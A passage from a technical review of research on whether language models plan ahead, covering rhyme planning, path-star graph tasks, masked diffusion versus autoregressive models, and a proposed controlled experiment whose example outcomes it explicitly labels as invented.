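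The study then looked for the attention heads that carry the rhyme to the line break. It ran the original prompt with only the last word's state replaced and recorded each head's output at the line break. It then ran the prompt without replacing that state, but replaced the outputs of selected heads with the recorded ones. Replacing the outputs of five heads, in layers 28 and 30, was enough to change the rhyme in 57% of cases, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole state at the best layer. Random sets of heads had no effect.

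These five heads move information about the rhyme to the line break, while the two heads that Maar and colleagues found in Gemma 2 9B move it from the first line to the words of the second line.

*Where's the Plan?* scored only the rhyme, so its patching results test forward planning but not backward planning. Maar and colleagues tested backward planning in Gemma 3 27B. Steering at the line break was slightly less effective than steering at the last word, but gave comparable results on their measures of planning. The line break is probably not the model's only source for the rhyme, because the model still planned well when they blocked attention to that position alone.

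### How much depends on the measure

Decodability is the least demanding measure, and the most misleading about how many models plan at the line break. A line break comes just after the rhyme word and can attend to it, so its state may contain the rhyme even if no later position uses it. Rofin and colleagues found that pre-cached features contribute less to look-ahead in Gemma 2 than directly useful ones, which is another reason not to treat successful prediction as evidence of a plan.

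Patching and steering results agree much better. When *Where's the Plan?* repeated its test with steering, Gemma-3-27B again relied on the line break, while Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B did not. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. The size of the effect is less consistent, since steering Gemma-3-27B changed the rhyme in 85% to 95% of cases across layers 30 to 40, well above the peak for patching. A steering vector averaged over many prompts and multiplied by 1.5 may affect the model more strongly than any state it would normally compute.

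The two studies seem to disagree about Qwen and Llama mainly because they use different standards for planning. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning universal, based partly on the effect of steering at the last word. *Where's the Plan?* treats relying on the last word as the alternative to forming a planning site at the line break. Both interpretations are consistent with a model that keeps the sound of "fright" at that word and uses it while writing the next line.

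If that sound also shapes the words in between, the model meets the two-part criterion in a weak sense, since the plan specifies only a sound. Planning a particular word seems to be harder for these models. Maar and colleagues tried to steer two Gemma models towards one of two rhyming words, "light" or "night". Steering changed the probability of a given word by at most 20 percentage points in the 9-billion-parameter model and 50 in the 27-billion-parameter one.

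The disagreement about backward planning in Qwen-3 is more substantial. Hanna and Ameisen found little in couplets, while Maar and colleagues found some at every size they tested. Their tests differ in sensitivity, partly because in Hanna and Ameisen's main comparison the model was still being steered when it chose the final word, which could hide a modest contribution from the words before it. Maar and colleagues removed both the steering and the first line, so only the second line could favour the rhyme. They also selected the best place to steer, whereas Hanna and Ameisen's search found only some of the rhyme features. Applying the regeneration test to Hanna and Ameisen's steered lines would show how much the scoring affects the result.

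The two studies' results may agree more than their conclusions do. In "bathed in a golden light", the word "golden" could be enough for a model to recover the rhyme, so the regeneration test can detect preparation that begins only one word before the end. Hanna and Ameisen also found phrases like this, and a mechanism that retrieves the rhyme late in the line. Neither study shows that the open models usually plan a whole line around its last word.

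The results on "a" and "an" differ for a similar reason. Hanna and Ameisen measured whether a model chose "an" without help, which their smallest models never did. Maar and colleagues measured whether steering changed how often a model used each article. The effect of boosting in the mid-sized Qwen models shows that a model can pass the second test while usually choosing the wrong article.

Model size affects many of these results, but it does not explain which models use the line break. Gemma 2 9B uses it, but the larger Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-70B do not. Something else about the architecture or training must matter, and neither study identifies it.

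### Planning horizon and the training loss

All of these models have causal masks, so the mask can't explain the differences among them. One possible cause is the training loss. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, tested its effect by training the same small decoder architecture in two ways. One version learned to predict the next token. The other learned multi-token prediction, in which separate output heads predict several upcoming tokens from the same hidden state. Both versions generated text one token at a time.

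The two decoders have the same attention mask, generation order and way of storing states, but one is trained to predict only the next token and the other to predict several upcoming tokens. At "Curie" in "Marie Curie was born in", multi-token training scores the state on how well it predicts later words such as "born" as well as "was". The comparison is relevant to masked models because masked training also rewards predicting words several positions ahead. If this kind of reward strongly affects planning, the multi-token decoder should prepare for later tokens more than the next-token decoder.

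Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured how closely the model's states before generation were related to its final-layer states at later steps. Because these states contain too many numbers to compare directly, they trained networks to compress each set into one of a fixed number of codes. They then calculated the mutual information between the codes A and B:

I(A; B) = sum of p(a, b) × log [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))], over all pairs of codes

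The result is zero if the codes are independent. Each value was divided by the largest in the same analysis, so the measure shows how the relationship changes with distance but not how strong it is overall.

On sentences from an artificial grammar, the value fell to about a fifth of its starting level within ten tokens, and slightly more slowly after multi-token training. When the model had to find a path through a graph, the value stayed high for later steps under both losses. For short paths, it was higher for the second intermediate node than for the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal.

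Each graph also had a second correct path and a decoy. The table gives the mutual information between the states before generation and the unused correct path, divided by the corresponding value for the decoy.

| Measure | Next-token training | Multi-token training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, short paths | 92% | 88% |
| Accuracy, long paths | 60% | 85% |
| Unused path relative to decoy, short paths | 7.60 | 6.29 |
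| Unused path relative to decoy, long paths | 1.45 | 1.82 |

Multi-token training clearly improved accuracy on long paths, but Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found no consistent difference in planning between the two losses. This is some evidence that a decoder can carry information about distant tokens without a loss on them, but only weak evidence that the loss has no effect on planning, because the measure doesn't test causation. The prompt contains the whole graph, so the model's states would be related to later steps even if it worked out each node only on reaching it. The ratio controls for this better because the decoy is also in the graph, but it still doesn't show that the model uses the information.

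Multi-token training also differs from masked training in that it still scores every position on the tokens that follow, and the model never has access to words on the far side of a gap. A null result here would not rule out an effect of the masked loss. The comparison also covered only artificial tasks, because Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used only next-token training for their model of ordinary text.

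Hanna and Ameisen suggest another way training could matter. In ordinary next-token training, the model always receives the correct earlier words. If it fails to predict "an", the training text supplies "an" anyway, and the model can then predict "accountant" without having planned for it. Training a model on its own output, as some reinforcement learning does, would make it continue from its own wrong article and might put more pressure on it to plan. Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models generally scored higher on their planning measures than base models, which fits this idea. But instruction tuning also changes the training text, so the higher scores may have another cause.

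## Testing planning in models that fill in masked text

The rhyme and article tests used decoders, which have no slot for a word they have not yet generated. In a masked diffusion model, the second line of a couplet might start as eight masked slots. The first seven can attend to the last, so a tentative prediction of "rabbit" there could influence the words before it. This would meet both parts of Hanna and Ameisen's criterion for planning.

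But if the model wrote "rabbit" first, it could fit the other words to it without any hidden plan. Masked diffusion allows any filling order in principle, as *Scheduling Thoughts* (2026) notes. In practice, models typically fill the slots where they are most confident first, according to *From Interface to Inference* (2026). A test for hidden planning therefore has to fix the filling order.

### What the slots contain at the start

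In *On the Role of Discreteness in Diffusion LLMs*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked at what LLaDA predicts before it has written anything. They gave the instruction-tuned model a question about whether brain cells can move, added 128 masked slots for the answer, ran the model once, and recorded the three most probable tokens at each slot.

In the first three slots, the model confidently predicted tokens that suited the question, such as "Yes" and "brain". In slots 12 to 29, its predictions were uncertain and had shifted towards "the" and punctuation. In later slots, it gave high probability to the end-of-text marker. Jin and colleagues saw the same pattern with 100 other prompts, and a similar one in Dream.

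LLaDA therefore doesn't usually start an answer with a particular word assigned to a distant slot. This is only weak evidence that it has no plan. If the answer is certain to contain "neurons", but the word is equally likely to fall in any of 20 slots, its probability at each slot is only 5%, and "the" may well rank higher. A hidden state can also contain information, such as a rhyme sound, without making any single word probable. In a couplet with a fixed line length, the position of the rhyme is known and the first line limits the choice of word, so the prediction for that slot could be much sharper.

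Tentative words in different slots may also belong to different plans. Jin and colleagues give the example of a model trained only on "He likes apple" and "I play tennis". With all three slots masked, the correct prediction for each slot is a 50% chance of each sentence's word. If the model fills all three at once, it produces one of the original sentences only a quarter of the time. Otherwise it produces a mixture such as "I likes tennis". Filling one slot at a time avoids this, because each choice can depend on the earlier ones.

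Dream's training may do less than LLaDA's to teach the model to predict distant words, because Dream's loss gives less weight to masked tokens that have no visible tokens nearby.

### The path-star task

A rhyme test depends on how well a model writes verse. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, introduced a simpler test of looking ahead, now called the path-star task. The model receives a graph in which several arms lead out from a central node, and has to write the path from the centre to the end of one arm. Here is a graph with five arms:

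- 7 → 12 → 40 → 3 → 31
- 7 → 25 → 16 → 38 → 9
- 7 → 8 → 22 → 47 → 14
- 7 → 44 → 5 → 29 → 36
- 7 → 19 → 33 → 2 → 41

The prompt lists the 20 links in random order, followed by the start (7) and the goal (14). The node numbers are random too, so the model can't memorise anything useful about them. The correct answer is 7, 8, 22, 47, 14.

Five links lead out of node 7, and nothing about them shows which arm ends at 14. A model that doesn't look ahead has a one-in-five chance of correctly choosing 8. After that, every step is easy because only one link leads out of each node. Every step is easy when working back from the goal, since only one link leads into 14 (from 47), one into 47 (from 22), and one into 22 (from 8).

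Next-token training gives the model the correct earlier nodes at every step, so to predict 22, it only has to find the link that starts at 8. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues. Once the model learns the shortcut, only the first step still trains it to work back from the goal.

That reward is hard to learn from because it gives no partial credit. Choosing 8 requires three backward lookups in a row. If the model could use any of ten rules for each lookup, only one of the 1,000 combinations would reliably give the right first step, and getting two of the three rules right would barely lower the loss.

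Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small GPT model, the pretrained GPT-2 large and the recurrent model Mamba on 200,000 graphs. The models fitted the training data perfectly, but on new graphs with d arms they chose the right arm only about 1/d of the time. To check for the shortcut, the researchers gave the models a random first step. On most graphs, the models then followed that arm to its end nearly 100% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

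Training on the reversed path solved the problem. Replacing the earlier answer tokens with uninformative ones during training also worked, but only on some of the easier graphs. Both changes leave the causal mask in place, so the mask alone doesn't explain the failure.

### Later results with decoders

Later work showed that the failure is less general than it first seemed. In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) traced the failure partly to how the prompt represents the graph, and found settings in which a bidirectional encoder solves the task consistently. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) found several small changes that let decoders learn the task, although the changes worked less well on larger graphs.

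One of these changes hides some of the earlier answer tokens during training. If 8 is hidden, the model can't predict 22 from the link that starts at 8, so it has to work back from 14 by two lookups. This gives it a shorter version of the hard problem to learn from. Masked diffusion training does this routinely, because it hides a random part of each answer.

In another change, Frydenlund listed the links of each arm in order from the centre outwards, though still mixed with links from other arms. Under the causal mask, each link could then attend to the one before it on its arm, and decoders could learn the task. This suggests that the mask accounts for some of the difficulty when the links are listed in random order.

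### Diffusion models start from the goal

*Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (Trainin, Abend and colleagues, 2026) directly compares a masked diffusion model with a decoder of the same transformer design, with 12 layers and about 21.5 million parameters. Both models used the same optimiser settings and trained on up to 50 million graphs, none of them repeated. The decoder had a causal mask, next-token training and left-to-right generation, so the comparison controls for scale and data but changes the mask, loss and generation order together.

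Both kinds of model could learn the task almost perfectly, but the decoder did so only if the loss was computed on the list of links as well as on the answer. As the graphs grew, the number of examples needed rose much faster for the decoder. Trainin and colleagues describe the difference as exponential, but some decoder runs reached the 50-million limit without learning the task, so the size of the gap on those graphs is unknown.

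When the diffusion model filled one slot at a time and chose the order itself, it used the asymmetry in the task by starting at the goal and working back to the centre. The next node on the correct arm was therefore already in the text when the model had to choose between the arms.

Trainin and colleagues changed the task to test whether this explained the difference:

| Task | What the model writes | Examples needed |
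|---|---|---|
| Original | The path from centre to goal | Many more for the decoder as graphs grow |
| Reversed | The path from goal to centre | About the same for both |
| First step only | The first node after the centre | About the same for both |
| First step given | The rest of the path | About the same for both |

When the diffusion model had to name only the first node (third row), it couldn't write the later nodes first, and it lost its advantage. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) also limits its version of the task to the first node, because finding that node makes the rest of the path trivial.

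This is good evidence that generation order explains most of the diffusion model's advantage here. The attention mask could still have an effect, because the two losses also differ. Masked training scores only some of the tokens in each example, and this weaker signal could offset a benefit from bidirectional attention.

If the slots already held the whole path in hidden form, the model should also be able to fill several at once. On a graph with two arms and paths of 20 nodes, its average accuracy at each position was above 99% when it filled one or two slots per step, but fell to 76% with four and 36% with eight. With eight, accuracy in the middle of the path was about 4%, whereas picking an arm at random and following it correctly would give 50%. The slots therefore don't seem to contain a usable version of the full path at the start. Trainin and colleagues see signs of longer-range lookahead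 in the failed attempts, but describe it as fragile.

The model doesn't always work backwards. On graphs with junctions at both ends and a known node in the middle, it started from the middle and worked outwards. When Trainin and colleagues made it finish the first five slots before starting the next five, it filled the first block forwards and the second mostly backwards. They don't report accuracy for this test, so it's unclear whether the model could still choose the right arm without writing the later nodes first.

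They call the reverse order a shortcut and conclude that the diffusion models did not learn to look ahead. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) found that the results of masked diffusion training on star graphs varied widely.

### What the two models compute about the graph

Trainin and colleagues also looked at the hidden states at the list of links. In the decoder, these states grouped nodes by distance from the centre. In the diffusion model, they contained little information about distance in most layers but kept the identity of each node for longer. This fits the two strategies, since working backwards requires only matching one node to the next.

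The prompt gives the goal after the list of links, so the decoder's states at the links can't depend on the goal. Distance from the centre is useful for any goal, and computing it early resembles looking up facts about Marie Curie before the question appears. The diffusion model can attend to the goal while it processes the links, so it has less need for such general preparation. Frydenlund puts the start and goal before the graph because decoders do better that way.

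But Trainin and colleagues did not test whether changing the distance information changes the decoder's answer, so it is unclear whether the decoder uses that information.

### Dream and DiffusionGemma

The same study compared full-size models on three planning benchmarks: 1,600 travel itineraries, 2,976 Countdown problems and 100 Sudoku puzzles. The diffusion models were Dream and DiffusionGemma, which is derived from Google's Gemma 4. The autoregressive models were Gemma 4, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-9B. None of the models had extra training on these tasks.

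The diffusion models had their clearest advantage on Countdown and Sudoku, and Trainin and colleagues describe DiffusionGemma as the strongest model overall. On the itineraries, Dream was competitive, but DiffusionGemma did much worse than the others. Trainin and colleagues attribute DiffusionGemma's poor result largely to answers in a format their scoring program could not read.

These results show that the diffusion advantage extends beyond artificial graphs, but they provide little evidence about its cause. The models differ in size, training data, instruction tuning and generation method, and Trainin and colleagues say the comparison is not causal. Dream and DiffusionGemma are also derived from autoregressive models, so they may have inherited some abilities from those models.

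### Masked slots as working space

A diffusion model might still benefit from masked slots before filling them. He et al. call such a slot a latent token when its hidden state helps the model fill another slot. To test how much latent tokens matter, they trained a version in which masked slots could attend to the visible text but not to each other. Accuracy fell from 80.2% to 68.1% on Sudoku, and from 96.9% to 71.5% on Zebra puzzles, where the model must work out who owns what from a list of clues.

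The restricted model was trained separately and may have learned a different method, so He and colleagues also built a model in which they could vary the number of latent tokens without retraining. More latent tokens generally improved accuracy on reasoning tasks. In a similar model trained on web text, adding latent tokens reduced the perplexity of the generated text from about 48 to 40, compared with 36.5 for a standard masked diffusion model.

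They then added latent tokens to an autoregressive model. This model, AR-MTP, has bidirectional attention and learns to predict all the remaining tokens, but it still writes from left to right and keeps only the next token at each step. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Model and order | Generating Sudoku boards | Solving Sudoku | Zebra | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard decoder, left to right | 27.4 | 5.5 | 54.7 | 2.6 |
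| AR-MTP, left to right | 78.3 | 53.6 | 68.8 | 8.6 |
| Masked diffusion, random order | 40.5 | 12.1 | 26.6 | 17.9 |
| Masked diffusion, most confident first | 86.4 | 80.2 | 96.9 | 27.3 |

The last two rows differ only in how the model chooses the next slot. Filling the slot with the most confident prediction first, instead of using a random order, raised accuracy on Sudoku puzzles from 12.1% to 80.2%, so generation order matters on this task too. With a random order, masked diffusion did worse than AR-MTP on three of the four tasks.

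AR-MTP did far better than the standard decoder without changing the generation order, but its mask and loss both differ from the decoder's. In another experiment, which separates these two differences, He and colleagues trained two versions of AR-MTP on Sudoku boards with 36 rows and columns. Both had the same attention and the same extra slots, but one had a loss on every slot it predicted and the other only on the next token. Adding slots improved the first version and made the second worse.

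This is some of the clearest evidence that the training loss matters, because access to later slots helped only when training also rewarded the model for predicting what belonged in them. It doesn't show planning in the strict sense, though. The model might use an empty Sudoku cell to store the digits still possible there, which would help it fill other cells without committing to a particular digit for that one.

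### Giving a diffusion model a plan

If bidirectional attention gave a model a good plan automatically, adding one to the prompt should help little. St Sauver (2026), in *Think First, Diffuse Fast*, tested this with the instruction-tuned version of LLaDA. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger autoregressive model, wrote a plan of about 100 tokens for each problem without access to the correct answer. LLaDA and Llama 3.1 8B then solved the problems with and without these plans. The table gives the percentage solved:

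| Benchmark | Llama alone | Llama with plan | LLaDA alone | LLaDA with plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.0 | 87.7 | 75.6 | 87.2 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 43.0 | 49.6 | 35.8 | 41.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 45.7 | 47.0 | 37.2 | 50.0 |
| Countdown | 19.1 | 31.2 | 19.1 | 31.2 |

Plans helped LLaDA about twice as much as Llama on GSM8K and far more on HumanEval. St Sauver argues that diffusion models have a coordination problem because they work on many positions at once and have little to coordinate around at the start. But the two models' gains were similar on MATH500 and equal on Countdown, and plans gave no clear benefit on small Sudoku puzzles. The identical Countdown scores are a surprising coincidence for such different models, and repeating the test would be useful.

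When LLaDA wrote its own plan and then used it, it scored 74.9% on GSM8K, about the same as without a plan. Plans from Llama 3.1 8B didn't help either (74.0%), and those from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model lowered the score to 68.8%. The benefit therefore seems to depend on how capable the planner is, and the experiment doesn't show that autoregressive models of LLaDA's size plan better than LLaDA does.

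Extra computation does not explain most of the gain. Doubling LLaDA's steps, so that it filled about one token per step instead of two, raised its GSM8K score only to 79.3%. A plan with the wrong strategy lowered the score to 59.3%, so the content clearly matters. Altering the numbers in the plans removed their whole benefit, lowering the score from 86.9% to 74.5% in the same test. St Sauver concludes that the numbers hardly matter because 74.5% is close to the score without a plan, but the comparison with intact plans is more relevant.

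At the first step, plan tokens made up 24% of the sequence but received 43% of the attention from the answer slots. This excess disappeared as the model filled in the answer. But misleading plans and random tokens also received extra attention, so attention alone doesn't show that the model uses a plan well.

Bidirectional attention evidently does not give LLaDA everything a good plan contains. LLaDA may still represent simpler things in advance, such as the last word of a line.

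### Carrying over the rhyme test

The rhyme test could answer this, but nobody seems to have run it on a masked diffusion model. Three literature searches found only studies of decoders, such as *Where's the Plan?* and the work of Maar and colleagues. An adapted test could work as follows:

1. Give the model the first line of a couplet, a line break, and a fixed number of masked slots followed by another line break. Make it fill the slots from left to right, one per step, so that it writes the rhyming word last.
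2. Before each step, make a copy of the text so far in which the first line ends in "fear" instead of "fright". Run the model on the copy and record its hidden states.
3. Patch these states into the original run at one position only: the last word of the first line, the line break after it, or the masked slot for the rhyme.
4. Stop patching before the model fills the last slot. Then check whether the earlier words of the second line now suit the new rhyme.

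The fourth step matters because the model predicts its final word from the state at the last slot (or, in Dream, at the position before it). Patching that state while the model writes the word would change the rhyme directly, even if the model had never planned it. If the experimenter stops patching before then, the model recomputes the state from the visible text, where the first line still ends in "fright". Any lasting effect must then come from the words the model wrote while the patch was in place.

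The experimenter can score those words with Maar and colleagues' regeneration test, putting a mask in place of the second line's last word. A run with "near" in the last slot from the start is a useful comparison. It shows how strongly a visible rhyme affects the earlier words, and so roughly how large an effect a hidden plan could have.

The patch has to be reapplied at every step because the model discards its old states. It should also cover the chosen layer and every layer above it. Otherwise, the slot could recover the original sound by attending to "fright" in a later layer.

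If patching the masked slot changes the earlier words, the model holds a plan at a position that a decoder doesn't have. If only patching the line break changes them, the model resembles Gemma-3-27B. The second line break is a useful control because no rhyme has to follow it. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found a feature for words that rhyme with "night" that was active at the first line break but not at the second. The control is weaker in a masked model because the second line break can attend to the rhyme slot.

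The fixed line length could make planning easier. Qwen-3 tends to retrieve the rhyme only near the end of the line, but a masked model that can attend to the closing line break could retrieve it immediately. Repeating the test with spare slots and no closing line break would show whether the fixed length makes a difference.

The decoder should match the diffusion model it is compared with as closely as possible. Nie and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter pair shares its data and architecture, but models of that size may rhyme too rarely. Dream and Qwen2.5-7B are larger, but Dream could have inherited its way of rhyming from Qwen2.5-7B. DiffusionGemma could likewise have inherited its way of rhyming from Gemma 4. That pair would still be interesting if Gemma 4 plans rhymes at the line break, as some earlier Gemma models do, because the experimenter could then test whether the conversion to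 diffusion moved the plan to the slot where the rhyming word will go.

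## An experiment that would separate the explanations

Comparing existing models cannot separate the effect of the attention mask from that of the training loss, because nearly every pair that differs in one also differs in the other. An experimenter could separate them by training four small models on facts about invented people, so that every fact the models could have learned is known. This is only a proposal, and the outcomes worked through for it are also invented.

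### Synthetic biographies

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) wrote a program that generated biographies of 100,000 people. For each person, it drew a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer independently at random. A sixth attribute, the city where the person worked, followed from the employer. Each biography had six sentences, one per attribute, and the program chose each sentence from about 50 templates.

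Allen-Zhu and Li trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2-style model on these biographies, fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, and tested it on the other half. When each person had one biography and the sentences always came in the same order, the model answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly. With five biographies per person, in different wordings and orders, it answered 96.6% correctly.

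Probes suggested a reason. After training on single biographies, a probe could predict a person's employer with about 2% accuracy until the token just before the employer, where accuracy rose to 99.5%. After training on the varied biographies, a probe could predict all six attributes almost perfectly before the text had mentioned any of them. Both models had a causal mask and a next-token loss, so the layout of the training text can determine whether a decoder looks up facts early. Any comparison of masks or losses therefore has to use identical training text.

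Allen-Zhu and Li also trained a bidirectional model, GBERT, which is their GPT-2 model without the causal mask. They trained it to fill in masked words, for about twice as long as the decoder. GBERT did well on birth dates and majors but poorly on the other attributes, whatever the layout of the text (they give the accuracies only in a graph). They attribute this to the training task. When "Bellevue" and "WA" appear side by side, the model can fill in either one from the other, so training does little to link them to the person. This doesn't happen with birth dates, whose parts don't predict one another, or with the many majors that are single words. The explanation is plausible, but the result can't confirm it because GBERT differs from the decoder in both mask and loss.

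The proposed experiment would change the biographies in three ways. First, every person would have six independent attributes, each with 100 possible single-token values. This would remove the "Bellevue, WA" problem and the link between employer and city. Second, each training example would be one sentence about one fact, such as "Anya Briar Forger was born in Princeton", and the model could not attend from one example to another. Third, half of the examples would put the question before the name, as in "The birthplace of Anya Briar Forger is Princeton".

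The third change makes the experiment a fair test of the loss explanation. If the word after a name is always "was" or "works", a loss at the name doesn't train the model to look up anything about the person. Some training examples should therefore put another attribute straight after the name, as in a headline: "Anya Briar Forger Princeton native works for Meta". Test prompts leave these descriptions out.

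Another advantage of synthetic people is that small models trained on their biographies store and use facts much as large language models do, according to earlier work described in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which used a similar dataset.

### The four models

| Model | Attention within the prompt | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | Causal | Next token, at every position |
| B | Causal | Answer only |
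| C | Bidirectional | Answer only |
| D | Bidirectional | Masked tokens, with LLaDA's varying ratio |

All four models have the same layers and widths, and their attention masks add no parameters. For each random seed, they start from the same weights and receive the examples in the same order. At test time, they all receive the same prompt followed by one mask token, and they predict the answer from the state at that token. An ordinary decoder doesn't need a mask token there, but training A, B and C with one lets every model give its answer at the same position.

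The key comparison is between B and C. Both learn from the same sentences, with a loss on one token per sentence. Each produces its answer in a single pass, so generation order and the reuse of stored states can't differ between them. The only difference is whether a prompt token can attend to later prompt tokens. If B holds more unasked attributes at "Forger" than C does, the mask is the cause.

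Ewer and colleagues trained a similar pair of models for Count3, the pair-counting task. Their decoder and prefix decoder differed only in attention over the first 16 numbers, and neither had a loss on those numbers. Other researchers have switched the mask while adapting a model to a task, with mixed results. In *StartLux-Decision* (2026), which fine-tuned models to choose among options, bidirectional attention helped at four of five model sizes, by up to 2.4 points, while scores varied by 0.2 to 0.7 points between random seeds. In *Project Ariadne* (2026), a model that plans chemical syntheses ranked the right route first for 22.5% of targets with causal attention over a basic prompt, and for 13.8% with bidirectional attention. These differences in task scores can't show what information a model holds at a name.

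Training from scratch matters for this comparison because, as *StartLux-Decision* warns, changing the mask of a causally trained model can disrupt its predictions. *PreDiff-LM* (2026) keeps causal attention over the prompt to preserve the computation that its starting weights had learned. It leaves open whether keeping causal attention there would help a model trained from scratch.

The usual experiment would compare A with D. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) and *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) both make this kind of comparison with the same transformer and data, but the mask and the loss still change together.

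### Why there is no bidirectional model with a loss on every token

A model with bidirectional attention and ordinary next-token loss would complete the design, but it would learn nothing useful from its prompts because every target in them is visible. For example, to predict the word after "Forger" in "Anya Briar Forger was born in", it could copy "was" from the next position.

Blocking each token from attending to the next one would not solve this. In the first layer, "born" could attend to "was", and in the second, "Forger" could attend to "born" and pick up "was" from there. *BERT* (2018) explains that it masks words because each word could otherwise indirectly "see itself". The answer-only loss avoids the problem because the answer isn't in the input.

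The experiment needs B because of this gap. Without B, the only causal model would be A, whose loss no bidirectional model can share in a single pass. Comparing A with B shows the effect of changing the loss under a causal mask, and comparing C with D shows the effect of a different change of loss under bidirectional attention.

In *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model*, Xue, Xie and colleagues (2025) separated attention from the training objective in another way. They shuffled the tokens of each text and trained a decoder to predict them in the shuffled order, telling it which position came next. This objective is mathematically equivalent to the masked diffusion objective, so they could compare masked diffusion with left-to-right prediction in the same decoder. The method is less suitable here, because whether "Forger" could attend to "born" would depend on the shuffle.

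### Measuring the subject state

**Unasked attributes.** The experimenter freezes the model, gives it prompts about one attribute, and trains a linear probe to predict a different attribute from the state at the last token of the name. Six attributes give 30 pairs of asked and unasked attributes. Each pair needs its own probe because a bidirectional model might store the employer differently when the question is about birthplace. The experimenter trains the probes on half of the people, chooses the layer using a quarter, and measures accuracy on the rest. Readability is the average accuracy over the 30 pairs, and guessing would score 0.01.

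Because the attributes are random, Forger's name gives no information about her employer, and a probe trained on other people can't infer it from her identity. If the probe does much better than guessing on new people, the model must have looked up at least part of the answer.

The experimenter should also probe for the attribute the prompt requests. If C's state at "Forger" contains that attribute but few others, the model looked up facts selectively. If the requested attribute is missing too, the model probably left the lookup to a later position. C may instead store facts at "Anya" or "Briar", which can also attend to the whole name, so a second set of probes should read all three tokens together.

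**Sensitivity to the question.** Let h(p, q) be the state at the last name token for person p and question q, averaged over several wordings of the question. Let h(p) be that person's average over all the questions, and h the average over everyone. Then

sensitivity = sum of |h(p, q) − h(p)|² / sum of |h(p, q) − h|²

where both sums cover all people and questions. The result is the share of the variation in the state that comes from the question. It is 0 if the question makes no difference, and in A and B it must be 0 whenever the subject comes first.

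A high value might mean only that the state carries a label for the question. Here are two invented cases in which the state is a single number:

| Case | Person | Birthplace question | Employer question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forger | 5 | 7 |
| 1 | Stokes | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | Forger | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | Stokes | 3 | 1 |

Sensitivity is 4/20, or 0.2, in both cases. In case 1, the employer question adds 2 to the number for both people, as a label would. In case 2, it raises the number for Forger and lowers it for Stokes, so the question changes what the state represents about each person. To separate the two cases, the experimenter can subtract each question's average effect from the states before calculating the top line. This gives the person-specific sensitivity, which is the relevant measure for selective lookup. It is 0 in case 1 and 0.2 in case 2.

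**Patching.** The experiment needs two kinds of swap. In a person swap, the experimenter keeps the question the same and replaces the states at Forger's name with those from a run about Stokes. If the model then gives Stokes's birthplace, it relies on those states. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends testing both whether a state is enough to restore an answer and whether replacing it breaks one, because the two tests can disagree. For example, if C holds the birthplace at both "Briar" and "Forger", replacing the state at one name may have little effect, even though either state would be enough to restore the answer.

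In a question swap, the person stays the same. The experimenter asks where Forger was born but replaces the states at all three name tokens, after every layer, with those from a run that asked for her employer. In B this should change nothing when the subject comes first. In C there are three likely results:

- The model still answers "Princeton". The states either contained her birthplace already or identified her well enough for a later position to look it up, and the probes can help tell which.
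- The model answers "Meta". It had already selected the answer at the name.
- The model gives some other answer. The states prepared for one question were no use for another.

The experimenter should repeat all these measurements with the question first.

### Two invented outcomes

These readability scores are made up, for prompts in which the subject comes first:

| Model | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 |
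|---|---|---|
| A (causal, loss on all tokens) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B (causal, loss on the answer) | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| C (bidirectional, loss on the answer) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| D (bidirectional, loss on masked tokens) | 0.40 | 0.85 |

Outcome 1 would support the mask explanation, because readability falls by 0.40 from B to C, where only the mask changes, but by 0.05 when the loss changes under either kind of attention.

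Outcome 2 would suggest that the loss explains the difference. Switching only the mask changes readability by 0.05, while removing the loss on prompt tokens lowers it by 0.40 in the causal model. B can't attend to the question when it processes the name, yet it looks up only about half as much there as A does and presumably looks up the rest later. The masked-token loss raises readability by 0.40 in the bidirectional model, perhaps because the question's wording is often masked, which makes more facts about the person useful. Training only A and D would have given 0.90 and 0.85, which might have suggested that neither the mask nor the loss mattered.

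Random variation between training runs limits how small a difference the experiment can detect. If each model is trained with five seeds and its scores have a standard deviation of 0.04, the standard error of each average is 0.04/√5, or about 0.018. The standard error of the difference between two averages is √2 times that, or about 0.025, so a 95% interval extends about 0.06 on either side of the measured difference. A difference of 0.40 would be easy to detect, but a measured difference of 0.05 would be consistent with no effect or with one as large as 0.11.

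The experimenter should fix the decision rules before training. One reasonable choice is to call a difference large if its whole 95% interval lies above 0.15, and small if the whole interval lies between −0.15 and 0.15. Any other result would require more seeds or a closer look. The threshold is arbitrary, but choosing it in advance prevents the experimenter from fitting it to the results.

| B minus C | A minus B | Conclusion |
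|---|---|---|
| Large | Small | The mask explains the extra attributes |
| Small | Large | The loss on prompt tokens explains them |
| Large | Large | Both contribute |
| Small | Small | Neither has much effect at this scale |

If both contribute, the experimenter can't assign a percentage to each without knowing whether the loss on prompt tokens has the same effect under bidirectional attention. No single-pass model can test this. If neither has much effect, four high scores would mean that models look up many facts at the name even when they can attend to the question and have no loss on the prompt, and four low scores would mean that they mostly don't.

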